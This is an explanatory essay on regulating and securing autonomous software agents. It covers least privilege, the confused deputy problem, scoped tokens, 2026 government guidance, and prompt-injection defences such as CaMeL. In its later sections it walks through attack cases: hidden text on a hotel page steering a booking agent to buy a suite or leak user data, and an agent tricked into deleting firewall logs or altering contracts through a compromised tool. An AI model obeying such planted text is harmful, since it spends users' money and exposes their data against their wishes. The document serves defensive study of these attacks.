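# Regulating the Design of Autonomous Software Agents: Security Requirements, Testing and the User

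## What it means to regulate the design of a software agent

An autonomous software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, without a person directing each step. Someone might ask an agent to clear a mailbox, repair a piece of software or arrange a holiday. Agents work with real accounts and money, so their mistakes can cause people serious losses, and engineers and lawyers have argued since the 1990s about how to prevent them. The law may help by forbidding certain actions and making people pay for damage. An agent's makers may also help by building it so that it cannot do a certain kind of harm, does it less often, or does it in a way that someone can put right afterwards. Regulating the design of agents means deciding, by law or by agreement within an industry, which of these built-in protections an agent must have.

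### What sets an agent apart from other software

Early legal writing on agents relied on a definition by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. In *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995), Maes called autonomous agents "computational systems that inhabit some complex, dynamic environment". They sense that environment and act in it on their own to achieve the goals or tasks their designers had in mind. A spreadsheet does not qualify because it does nothing until someone types. A thermostat senses and acts unattended, but its environment is a single temperature reading, which is hardly complex. Maes's definition does not depend on any particular technology, and it covers the products of 2026 as well as those of 1995.

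Heckman and Wobbrock (1999), in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, examined what was new for the law in the definition. An ordinary program responds to each user action, such as a key press, whereas an agent accepts a task and carries it out alone, so the user may not be there to take back control when something goes wrong. Blame is also harder to assign. Someone who drives a car into a wall is normally at fault, but someone whose agent ruins a file while they are asleep did not choose that act and may have had no way to foresee it.

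An agent's environment matters as much as its lack of supervision. On the internet, an agent encounters content posted by other people, some of whom want something from it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of European law, opens with a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with improved models and better oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Most of that difference presumably came from what people at each office tried on the machine, which no designer controls.

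An agent may also change as people use it. *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents* (Wobbrock, 1998) describes a mail agent whose user always saves messages from Professor Chomsky. The agent detects the pattern and writes itself a rule to save them, which makes it slightly different from the program its designer released. Companies can now change an agent after release as well. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began routing the tasks of its Dots agents to several different models in November 2026. As a result, the model that handles a user's errand may change from one month to the next.

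### How a present-day agent works

The agents of 2026 have two main parts, a model and a scaffold. The model is a trained network, usually a large language model, that takes in text and produces text, and its output determines what the agent does next. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, memory and limits. A tool is any operation the scaffold will carry out when the model's output calls for it, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or charging a card. Memory is text that the scaffold stores and later adds to the model's input, because the model by itself normally keeps nothing from one task to the next.

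A booking agent might have access to its user's mailbox, the web and a payment card. The user writes, "Book me a trip to the conference in Lisbon in March, for no more than 600 euros." The agent then carries out the request in a loop.

1. The scaffold puts together a text. It contains the standing instructions of the provider (the company that built the agent), the user's request, anything relevant from memory, and a description of each tool.
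2. The model reads this text and produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool, in a fixed format that the scaffold can recognise. Here it requests a mailbox search for "Lisbon".
3. The scaffold checks that it allows such a request, runs the search, and adds the emails it finds to the end of the text.
4. The model reads the longer text. One email gives the opening session as nine in the morning on the 12th, so the model requests a search for flights on the 11th.
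5. The loop goes round again, perhaps dozens of times, through airline sites, hotel pages and forms. At some point the model requests a payment and the scaffold charges the card. The loop stops when the model reports that the trip is booked, or when it gives up.

The model only produces text that requests a card payment, and the scaffold then makes the payment or refuses it. A designer can therefore put a spending limit in two places. A sentence in the model's instructions ("never spend more than 600 euros") makes overspending less likely, since the model will usually follow it. A check in the scaffold that compares each price with 600 euros enforces the limit whatever the model produces, provided that the check works and every payment passes through it.

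Two large companies launched agents of this kind for consumers in September 2026. Meta's Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts the user connects, and have been available to anyone with a $20 monthly subscription since 2 December. Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes a dedicated secure computer with its own browser, on which the agent works across a person's apps and learns from their conversations.

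### Rules about agents and features of agents

People use the word "regulation" for several different things here, and much confusion comes from running them together. Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, supplied a way to keep them apart. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, argued that four kinds of constraint regulate what people do:

- Law threatens a punishment from the state.
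- Social norms work through the disapproval of a community.
- The market works through price.
- Architecture is the built or physical world as people find it: a wall stops a person from seeing into the next room. On the internet, code plays this part. A site that demands a password shuts out anyone who lacks one.

The constraints take effect at different times. Law and norms mostly punish people after they act, although people may also absorb a norm and obey it unprompted. Price and architecture constrain people as they act. Lessig gave the example of a brick wall, which stops people when they try to walk through it.

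Law can also work through the market, norms and architecture. Lessig's example is a government that wants people to smoke less. It can ban smoking, which is law acting directly. It can tax cigarettes, which uses the market, or pay for an advertising campaign, which uses norms. It can also order manufacturers to cut the nicotine in each cigarette, which changes the architecture of the product.

Suppose the booking agent, with its limit of 600 euros, buys a non-refundable ticket for 4,000. A legislature that wants to prevent this could make a rule on conduct that forbids any company running an agent to charge a customer more than the customer agreed to pay. The company would then break the law by making the charge, and a regulator could fine it.

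The legislature might instead leave conduct unregulated and decide who bears the loss. A liability rule could place the 4,000 euro loss on the user, the provider, or the deployer (the business that put the agent into service, such as a travel company). Such a rule applies only after harm has occurred, but a provider who expects to pay has a reason to build carefully beforehand. Heckman and Wobbrock wrote their article for designers in that position.

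A third kind of law regulates the design of the product. It could require that every agent with access to a payment card let its user set a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed. A provider would breach this design requirement by releasing an agent without this feature, even if no customer lost money.

The limit itself, a few lines in the scaffold, is a design measure, meaning a property built into an agent before use that makes some harm impossible, less likely or easier to correct. In Lessig's terms it is architecture, and it needs neither a judge nor a law to work. A provider may add a spending limit because customers ask for one, or because its engineers would consider it poor work to leave one out. Schenck (2026), for instance, reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Meta gave Muse a companion agent called Sentinel, which helps keep Muse from doing things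 online that its user has not approved. Conversely, a statute can require a feature that the product lacks or that is present but broken.

A statute can combine these kinds of rule. Lessig imagined one with a design requirement that web browsers include a "kids mode", which would signal to websites that a child is browsing. It also had a rule on conduct, under which websites that receive the signal must block material harmful to minors. Lessig thought the browser requirement would be easy to enforce because two companies then made 90 percent of browsers and could hardly hide. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is similarly mixed. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as combining outright prohibitions with conformity assessment, a procedure borrowed from product safety law in which a provider shows before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. They doubt that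 this suits agents. They argue that the Act rests on the assumptions that a system's boundaries can be defined when it goes into service and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that both are harder to sustain for a program that adapts and acts by itself.

Lessig was describing constraints on people, and these work differently on a software agent. A fine or a colleague's contempt deters someone who can foresee it and wants to avoid it, but an agent has no money or reputation of its own to lose. A high price will stop an agent on a fixed budget, but only because somebody built the budget in. A model may well have absorbed human norms from the text it trained on, but those norms then constrain it through its training, which is part of how the provider makes the product. Law therefore has to reach an agent through its provider, deployer or user, while a design measure acts on the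 agent directly. This is a large part of the appeal of regulating design.

*Regulation by Software* (2005), a reply to Lessig, argues that software is neither law nor architecture and constrains people in its own way. It applies rules rigidly, people often cannot see how it works, they cannot ignore it, and it can fail all at once. The spending limit in the scaffold fits this description. It will block a fare of 601 euros that the user would have paid, and one programming error can remove it for every customer at once. The model fits less well because it does not apply fixed rules, and may fail to follow an instruction it has followed a hundred times before. A measure that relies on the model's behaviour is therefore a weaker constraint than either Lessig or his critic described, even when it looks identical to the user to one built into the scaffold.

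### Wobbrock's thesis of 1998

Jacob Wobbrock set out most of this problem as a Stanford undergraduate, in the honours thesis that gave the example of the mail agent. Agents were new then and were called "softbots", short for software robots. The thesis opens with a story in which a lawyer at home has an on-screen assistant look for a cheap motorboat, fetch a memo from the office and reserve two theatre seats. Wobbrock pointed out that most of the technology the assistant would need already existed. General Magic's program Night on the Town, arguably a forerunner of the booking agent, bought theatre tickets, made dinner reservations and ordered flowers. He then listed what could have gone wrong in the story. The boat might have been stolen, the agent might have entered a forbidden system while fetching the memo, and the theatre tickets might have been fraudulent.

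After a long treatment of liability, the last chapter turns to prevention. One of the two kinds of prevention it describes is design, which covers security, testing and consideration of the user. Security includes encryption, programming languages that stop an agent from altering other programs, and a command to recall a travelling agent. Testing includes trials on simulated computers, though Wobbrock conceded that no one can test an agent in every state it might reach. Considering the user means making the agent predictable and having it report what it has done.

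Wobbrock also proposed three policy solutions. He wanted to limit the power people give to agents, so that no agent would make the final decision on a crucial matter and users could always rescind a purchase. He wanted stronger privacy law, perhaps with a commission to enforce it. And he wanted the public to stop admiring the "hacker cowboy", the romanticized computer criminal seen in films. In Lessig's scheme, this last proposal concerns norms.

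Wobbrock's main claim is that neither design nor law is enough on its own. Designers can reduce the threat from agents, but "not all problems will be solved with code", and lawmakers must deal with the rest. The law, in his view, can deter privacy violations but cannot prevent them. He argued from general principles and a handful of early products, so the thesis offers little evidence of how much the design solutions could achieve. Some of it is also out of date. Much of its discussion of security concerns mobile agents, programs that carried their data from server to server and ran on each one, whereas Muse stays on a computer that Meta provides and acts through a browser and the user's accounts.

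The two halves also overlap more than the chapter headings suggest. The requirement that a user be able to rescind an agent's purchase appears under policy, but a legislature could achieve it through contract law, by making such purchases voidable, or through a design requirement, by making providers build in a delay before payment. Brazier, Oskamp and colleagues (2003), a Dutch group of computer scientists and lawyers, later worked on this overlap in *ALIAS*. For tasks such as closing a contract or processing data without faults, they set the legal analysis beside technical measures. They sorted the measures for liability by who would take them: the designer, the user, the agent's owner, or the platform it runs on.

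Pairing measures with rules in this way raises the question of whether security, testing and attention to the user can replace legal rules for agents and, if only in part, for which harms. If the booking agent could not spend more than its user allowed, a rule about who pays for its overspending would be unnecessary. Wobbrock answered the question quickly and with little evidence.

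## Limiting what an agent is able and permitted to do

Wobbrock put security first among his design solutions. For an agent, much of security consists of limiting which files, which accounts and whose money it can reach. The underlying principle, least privilege, comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which proposed that every program and every user should hold only the privileges the job requires. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to limit the damage a flaw could do. In one of their examples, an airline reservations clerk has to make and cancel bookings for named passengers but does not need to print the passenger list for a flight. If the clerk cannot print it, a police request for the list has to go to a manager.

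Two more of their principles matter for agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. An omission from a list of permitted shops blocks a purchase, and the user will soon complain, but an omission from a list of forbidden shops lets a purchase through, and perhaps nobody notices. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object, even by a program that has passed earlier checks.

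### Permission and authority

A list of an agent's permissions can badly understate what it can do. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro distinguished permission, which covers the actions a program may take on things it can reach directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In a mailing-list exchange between Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026), Karp gave the example of someone who may only call a service but has the authority to change a database because the service updates it.

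The booking agent can read its user's mailbox, and many websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent by email. If the agent can also open web pages, it may therefore be able to take over the user's account at any of those sites, although nobody gave it permission to do so. This makes permission to read mail riskier than it sounds, even though reading itself alters nothing.

Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder had meant least permission or least authority, and considered the difference enormous. Authority is what matters for preventing harm, but it is much harder to work out than permission. A designer can read an agent's permissions off a settings page, but its authority also depends on how every program it deals with behaves. An analyst who assumes that all those programs are hostile gets a safe upper bound on the agent's authority, but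 that bound may be far too pessimistic.

Ordinary software has never followed least privilege closely. On the operating systems that Miller and Shapiro examined, a game of Solitaire ran with all of its user's authority. It needed only to draw a window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game, but it could also have searched the user's email and sold what it found without breaking the system's rules.

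One reason programs get more access than they need is the way people tell them what to work on. The Unix command "cp" copies a file whose name the user types. Since the user might type any name, cp needs the power to open every file that the user can open. With the command "cat", the user can have the shell open the source and destination files first and pass only those to the program. Similarly, a user who asks a booking agent to "find the conference in my mail" has to give it access to the mailbox, but could instead forward it the organisers' email.

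### The confused deputy

A person who delegates a task to a program gives it some of their authority, which can then be misused without a break-in. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers using its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics in a company directory, so staff gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a customer who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the destination for debugging notes, the compiler used its own permission and overwrote the file.

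Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. Its code was correct until someone widened the compiler's rights. Tymshare first added a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a thing and carry the right to use it. A customer would then have to supply a capability for the output file, so a customer with no right to the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

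An agent with broad permissions can be tricked into misusing them. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States give an example in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company's update agent can write to any file on its machines. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

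A language-model agent is easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, which received the file name separately from its own code. A model receives strangers' emails in the same text as its instructions, so an outsider can plant commands in an email, an attack known as prompt injection. Least privilege limits what a confused agent can do, though it doesn't prevent the confusion.

### Expiry and recall

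The best-known limits on agents in the 1990s came from General Magic's programming language Telescript. *Mobile Agents* presented the company's vision of an electronic marketplace for such agents. Each agent carried a permit. According to the company's patent, by White, Helgeson and Steedman, the permit defined what the agent could do and how much it could use, so that it could not overload the network by accident or without authorization.

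According to a 1994 mailing-list post, *More crypto in real life…*, a permit could grant an agent the right to use a particular instruction, such as the one for cloning itself. The permit also limited the agent's lifetime, size and total resource consumption, which was measured in units called teleclicks. The system immediately destroyed any agent that exceeded one of these limits.

Wobbrock recommended such a time limit, which he called "D-day", alongside his recall order. Heckman and Wobbrock added a variant in which an agent destroys itself after losing contact with its user for some time.

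Today the time limit usually applies to the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys or other proofs that a service requires before granting access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. Revocation, which cancels a credential early, has replaced the recall order. It is more dependable because the bank or mail service stops accepting the credential, whatever the agent does. A recall order had to reach the agent, wherever it was on the network, and the agent's own code had to carry it out.

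Revocation depends on complete mediation, which means checking permission at every access. A service that checks a credential once and remembers the result may keep accepting it after it has been revoked. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about remembered checks in 1975, and the 2026 guidance describes a scenario with the same mistake. A customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and an attacker who has taken over one of its components uses them to reach customers' accounts. Revocation also cannot protect an email that the agent has already read.

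Cutting off access can also cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that suddenly withdrawing access may severely disrupt a legitimate user. Heckman and Wobbrock noted that an agent whose certificate expires while it is away can cause unexpected problems. If the booking agent's credential expires after it has paid for the flight but before it has paid for the hotel, the user has a flight but no hotel.

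### Tokens in place of passwords

Agents in the 1990s also needed a way into protected sites. Wobbrock described "password passing", in which an agent that reached such a site referred the password request back to its user, who could supply the password if authorised. This kept a person in control of every entry, but the agent had to wait for the user to reply. In an automatic version, the computer that had launched the agent supplied a password it shared with the receiving computer.

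A password normally gives an agent access to everything in an account, but a token can limit that access. A token is a string of characters that a service issues and later accepts as proof of permission. Under OAuth, a common standard for such tokens, the user signs in directly with the mail service, which then issues a token to the agent. The agent never receives the password, and the token's scope sets out what the agent may do, such as read the calendar but not send mail. *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that allows finer distinctions. For example, it can express permission for a single payment of up to 600 euros to a named airline.

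Practice lags well behind these standards. Drawing on public comments and talks with industry, NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords. Developers often equip agents with long-lived keys to other companies' services because that is the fastest way to get something working. Such a key may give anyone who obtains a copy access to the whole service, and copies are left unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to tie a token to a separate secret key that stays with the rightful holder, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

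### Safe languages and sandboxes

Wobbrock favoured building mobile agents in programming languages with built-in security, such as Java, Safe-Tcl and Telescript. Java, for instance, verified code before running it. An agent whose language kept it from altering other programs could not spread like a worm, though Wobbrock accepted that it could not repair those programs either. His simulated computers, known as virtual machines, were for testing agents.

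Restricting the programming language works when an agent's code contains all of its behaviour. A language-model agent can write new programs in almost any language, so the restriction has to apply to the environment it runs in. A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can act without affecting systems outside it. For agents that run on a person's own computer, NIST suggests a tightly controlled container in which the agent can run code and commands but access little else. The six agencies advise companies to keep high-risk agents in separate domains and to deny agents write access to the logs, so that an agent cannot erase the record of its actions.

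A sandbox cannot block what an agent needs for its work. Muse has its own computer, so a bad command there need not damage anything on the user's laptop, but the sandbox still has to let Muse send emails and make bookings.

### Agent identity

Wobbrock suggested that an interceptor check each mobile agent's identification before the agent reached a host, and send unknown agents back where they came from. This resembles the dial-back devices that some telephone systems of the 1990s used to protect computers. Such a device intercepted an incoming call, checked the caller's identification and rang the number on file for that person, so an impostor calling from elsewhere could not get in.

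The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want developers to give each agent an identity backed by its own cryptographic keys and list it in a trusted registry. They also want systems to reject any agent or key that isn't in the registry. A company can then cut off one agent without locking out its user. It can also tell from its records whether the person or the agent made a payment, which it cannot do when both use the same password. NIST considers this problem especially serious for financial transactions and health information, where it must be possible to prove who did what.

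Identifying which agent acted does not show whether someone else was directing it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out these actions.

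### The official guidance of 2026

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the six agencies' joint guidance on 1 May. Besides the measures above, the guidance advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises them to consider simpler alternatives, including dropping the task.

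The agencies worry about "scope creep", in which an agent ends up with more access than its function requires, such as a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings. They recommend granting extra rights for one part of a task, withdrawing them as soon as it is finished, and forbidding agents to change their own privileges. Until standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

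The guidance is non-binding advice to organisations. Read strictly, it would rule out a booking agent with access to a payment card and an entire mailbox, yet companies already sell consumers agents with that sort of access.

NIST is working on the technical side but has so far mostly asked questions. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, issued in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent could prove its authority to act on someone's behalf, how to issue and revoke its keys, and whether its identity should last for one task or longer. They listed existing standards that might help, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities.

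Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is difficult to apply to an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need to take. The principle is easiest to apply to a job whose tasks are known in advance, such as an airline clerk's. A booking agent may discover halfway through that its user needs a visa, or that a strike has closed the airport.

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's NCCoE, which runs the project, plans to publish practical guidance, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, so far offers the concept paper and an online hub with a summary of the comments. The project begins with agents inside companies. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources and may turn to individuals' agents later, so it does not yet cover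 a consumer's booking agent that visits an airline's website.

### Two booking agents compared

Suppose two people each want to attend the conference in Lisbon for no more than 600 euros. One gives a "card agent" a payment card with a 5,000 euro limit and access to the whole mailbox. The other gives a "token agent" a payment token and forwards it the organisers' email. The issuer will accept the token for one day, only at travel sellers, and for up to 600 euros in total.

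| | Card agent | Token agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it can pay | Any business that accepts the card | Travel sellers |
| Greatest direct loss | 5,000 euros | 600 euros |
| Access after one day | Unchanged | No further payments |
| Mail it can read | The whole mailbox | One email |

The token reduces the maximum direct loss (money charged before any refund) by 4,400 euros, or 88 percent. This holds however badly the model behaves and whoever is directing it, because the issuer enforces the limit outside the agent. But the limit must apply to the total. If the 600 euros applied to each purchase, the agent could buy ten tickets at 550 euros each. The expiry date also matters, because if the card's limit renews every month and its owner does not check the statements, the card agent could lose another 5,000 euros the next month. The card agent's access to the mailbox may also expose other accounts,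 in which case losses could exceed 5,000 euros.

The token protects much less against ordinary mistakes. Suppose the agent confuses the months and buys a non-refundable ticket for 11 April instead of 11 March, at 580 euros. The payment goes through because the airline is a travel seller, the price is below the cap and the token is still valid. None of these conditions checks whether the ticket is the one the user wanted. The user loses 580 euros and may have to buy a second ticket at a higher price or miss the conference. Either agent could make this mistake, and the token makes it no less likely.

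Private data can also leave through a channel that the agent is permitted to use. The agent must be able to send text to travel sellers, because an airline needs the passenger's name and perhaps a date of birth and passport number. But an agent that can type a request for a quiet room into the special requests box on a hotel's booking form can also type in a paragraph from a private email. The token agent can leak less because it has read only one email, but the payment cap does not limit what it writes in the box.

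Saltzer and Schroeder called control over information after its release "putting strings on information". In their example, a tax adviser must not pass a client's income on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found that few computer systems could enforce such limits, and that those few did so incompletely. They also pointed out that contracts can provide some of the protection that a computer does not, so the adviser's client would have to rely on the law.

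### Why agents often hold all their user's rights

The token agent is also less useful. It cannot pay the conference fee, because the organisers are not a travel seller. If the airline cancels the flight a week later, the agent cannot buy another without a new token. The card agent could do both while its user was asleep, which is much of what people want from an agent. Heckman and Wobbrock observed in 1999 that mobile agents often needed all of their user's access rights to do their work. The user could issue a narrow token and widen it on request, but the agent would then have to wait for a person at each request, which is also the weakness of password passing.

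Agents get broad access partly because it makes them more useful and partly because it takes less work to set up. NIST reports that many people run agents on their own computers under their own accounts because it is convenient. The agent then starts with all of the user's permissions, just as Solitaire did. Narrower access requires somebody to decide in advance which files, sellers and amounts the task needs, and services that can enforce those limits.

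Inside a company, one department can impose those arrangements on everyone. A consumer's agent deals with shops and airlines that have no control over its identity. If it signs in with its user's password, they may not be able to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in, is looking at ways to give agents their own credentials, tied to their users' identities. NIST says this work is in its early phases and expects consumers to keep sharing their passwords until the secure way to connect an agent is also the easy way.

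## Keeping an agent from obeying text planted by others

A narrow token limits what a misled agent can spend, but it does not stop prompt injection, in which someone plants commands in material the agent reads. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, considers this the most significant risk for agents that use tools, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). In June, OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel still called it an "unresolved problem," according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

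### Why a model confuses data with instructions

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website that looks up customers by name sends its database a command in a language called SQL. If the programmer builds the command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, a visitor can type a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command first, with a placeholder for the name, and then sending the name separately. The database interprets the command before it receives the name, so it treats any SQL in the name as ordinary text.

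Language models offer no equivalent. The booking agent's model reads the user's request and every email and web page as one sequence. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this the original sin of language models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, adds that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one category of text while safely applying them to another. The scaffold can mark where a web page begins and ends, and providers can train a model to give less weight to the text between the marks, but this behavior is learned and may fail. There is no faulty line of code to patch, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to change how the parts of the agent fit together.

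### From a hotel page to a booked suite

Suppose the booking agent has a payment token with a cap of 600 euros. It has bought a flight to Lisbon for 220 euros and now needs a room for two nights. One hotel offers a standard room for 160 euros and a suite for 350. Someone at the hotel has added an instruction to the description, in white text on a white background, for booking software to choose the suite.

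1. The model requests the hotel's page, and the scaffold fetches it.
2. The scaffold adds the page to the end of the model's text. The colour of the letters is lost, so the hidden line now looks like any other.
3. The model reads the whole text. The user never specified a type of room, the hidden line does, and the model requests a reservation for the suite.
4. The scaffold checks the request. The agent may book rooms, the hotel is a travel seller, and the total of 570 euros is under the cap. The payment goes through.

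The user has paid 190 euros too much and receives an ordinary confirmation. The agent stayed within its permissions, so least privilege could not have prevented this. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss the same trick and a more harmful version, in which the hotel's description gets the agent to put the user's data in the comments field of the booking form. Someone unconnected to the hotel could also hide text in a calendar event, for example to make the agent return a link that leaks the user's other appointments.

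### Lowering the odds or removing the opportunity

Many defences try to make the model less likely to obey planted instructions. Providers train models to resist instructions that arrive in outside material. Developers add filters, often models themselves, that look for planted instructions and delete them before the agent reads the page. More simply, a scaffold can repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or encode that text so that its origin stands out. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and point out that they generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

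Such defences have improved a good deal. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks on each of several models without further protection. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 36.1 percent of them, and the newer GPT-5.5 in none. The researchers warn against treating this as immunity, since stronger attacks than the ones they tested might succeed. Defences that only make attacks less likely to succeed have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

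Willison objects that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is useless in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 percent. If each new wording had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred wordings would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer tries.

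The alternative is an architecture in which obeying the planted text is impossible or does no harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. This is stricter than giving the agent few permissions, because what the agent may do also depends on what it has read. For example, an agent might be allowed to send email only until it opens a stranger's web page.

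They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard while it relies on the current kind of language model. They ask which less general agents could be useful and resistant to planted text, and offer six patterns for building them.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the developers did not foresee, and any reaction to what an action turns up |
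| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside material | Steps whose need becomes clear only along the way |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not split into small questions about single documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | A planner that can read the material and think again |
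| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | The same, and the program must anticipate what it will meet |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's wording once the model has turned it into a query | Details of the request that did not make it into the query |

The last pattern protects against text planted in the user's own request, which can get there when the user pastes in a passage from a website. The others protect against text planted in material the agent fetches, and they leave different gaps. Under "plan, then execute", for example, an agent asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss will email only the boss, but text planted in the calendar can still change what the email says.

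Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider several designs for a booking assistant. A classifier that rejects requests unrelated to booking judges each request as a whole, so someone can slip in an unrelated demand beside a genuine one. Limiting the agent to the user's own access protects other people's calendars but doesn't stop the agent from obeying instructions planted in a hotel's description. Hiding the descriptions of calendar events helps, since an agent looking for a free evening needs only the times. In the strongest design, the agent makes a fixed plan from the user's request and passes all third-party text to a model without tools.

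### How CaMeL works

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, and fixes a weakness in it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. In Willison's design, the model that reads the notes cannot send anything, but text planted in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner never sees the address, so it will send the document to the attacker.

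CaMeL would handle the Lisbon trip roughly like this.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: search the mailbox for the conference, extract the dates, find flights, find hotels, compare prices, pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the emails and web pages as variables. The planning model can refer to a variable by name but never sees what is in it.
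3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a set form, such as a date or a price.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so a date taken from an email still counts as coming from that email.
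5. Before each tool call, a security policy examines the tool, the values going into it and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. A policy for email might let a message go to a known address and ask the user about any other.

The hotel's hidden line now reaches only the quarantined model. It cannot add a mailbox search or a second payment, because the program was complete before the agent opened the page. A policy against sending mailbox contents to hotels would stop the program from copying an email into the comments field. The line might still get the suite booked, depending on how the program chooses a room. If the program uses the quarantined model only to extract each room's price and then picks the lowest, the line can succeed only by making that model report a false price. If the program has the quarantined model choose the best room for the user, the line may well steer that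 choice to the suite.

The design can also protect privacy. Extracting a date is easier than planning a trip, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then never see the mail.

### What the protection costs

Agents complete fewer tasks when they use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of the planning restriction alone, with no security policies set. They gave five models 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. With CaMeL in every agent, completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. The experimenters had to add a full description of each tool's output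 format to get reasonable results.

The policies add a drawback of their own. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL three times, without attacks, on each of 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection.

| Model | Planner and quarantined model only | With security policies as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

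Sixteen tasks give only a rough estimate, but the drop is large. Garby and colleagues attribute it to policies so strict that they make many tasks impossible. Some tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, for instance by making a payment, which a rule against untrusted data in payments forbids. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a similar result from a run on all of AgentDojo, in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

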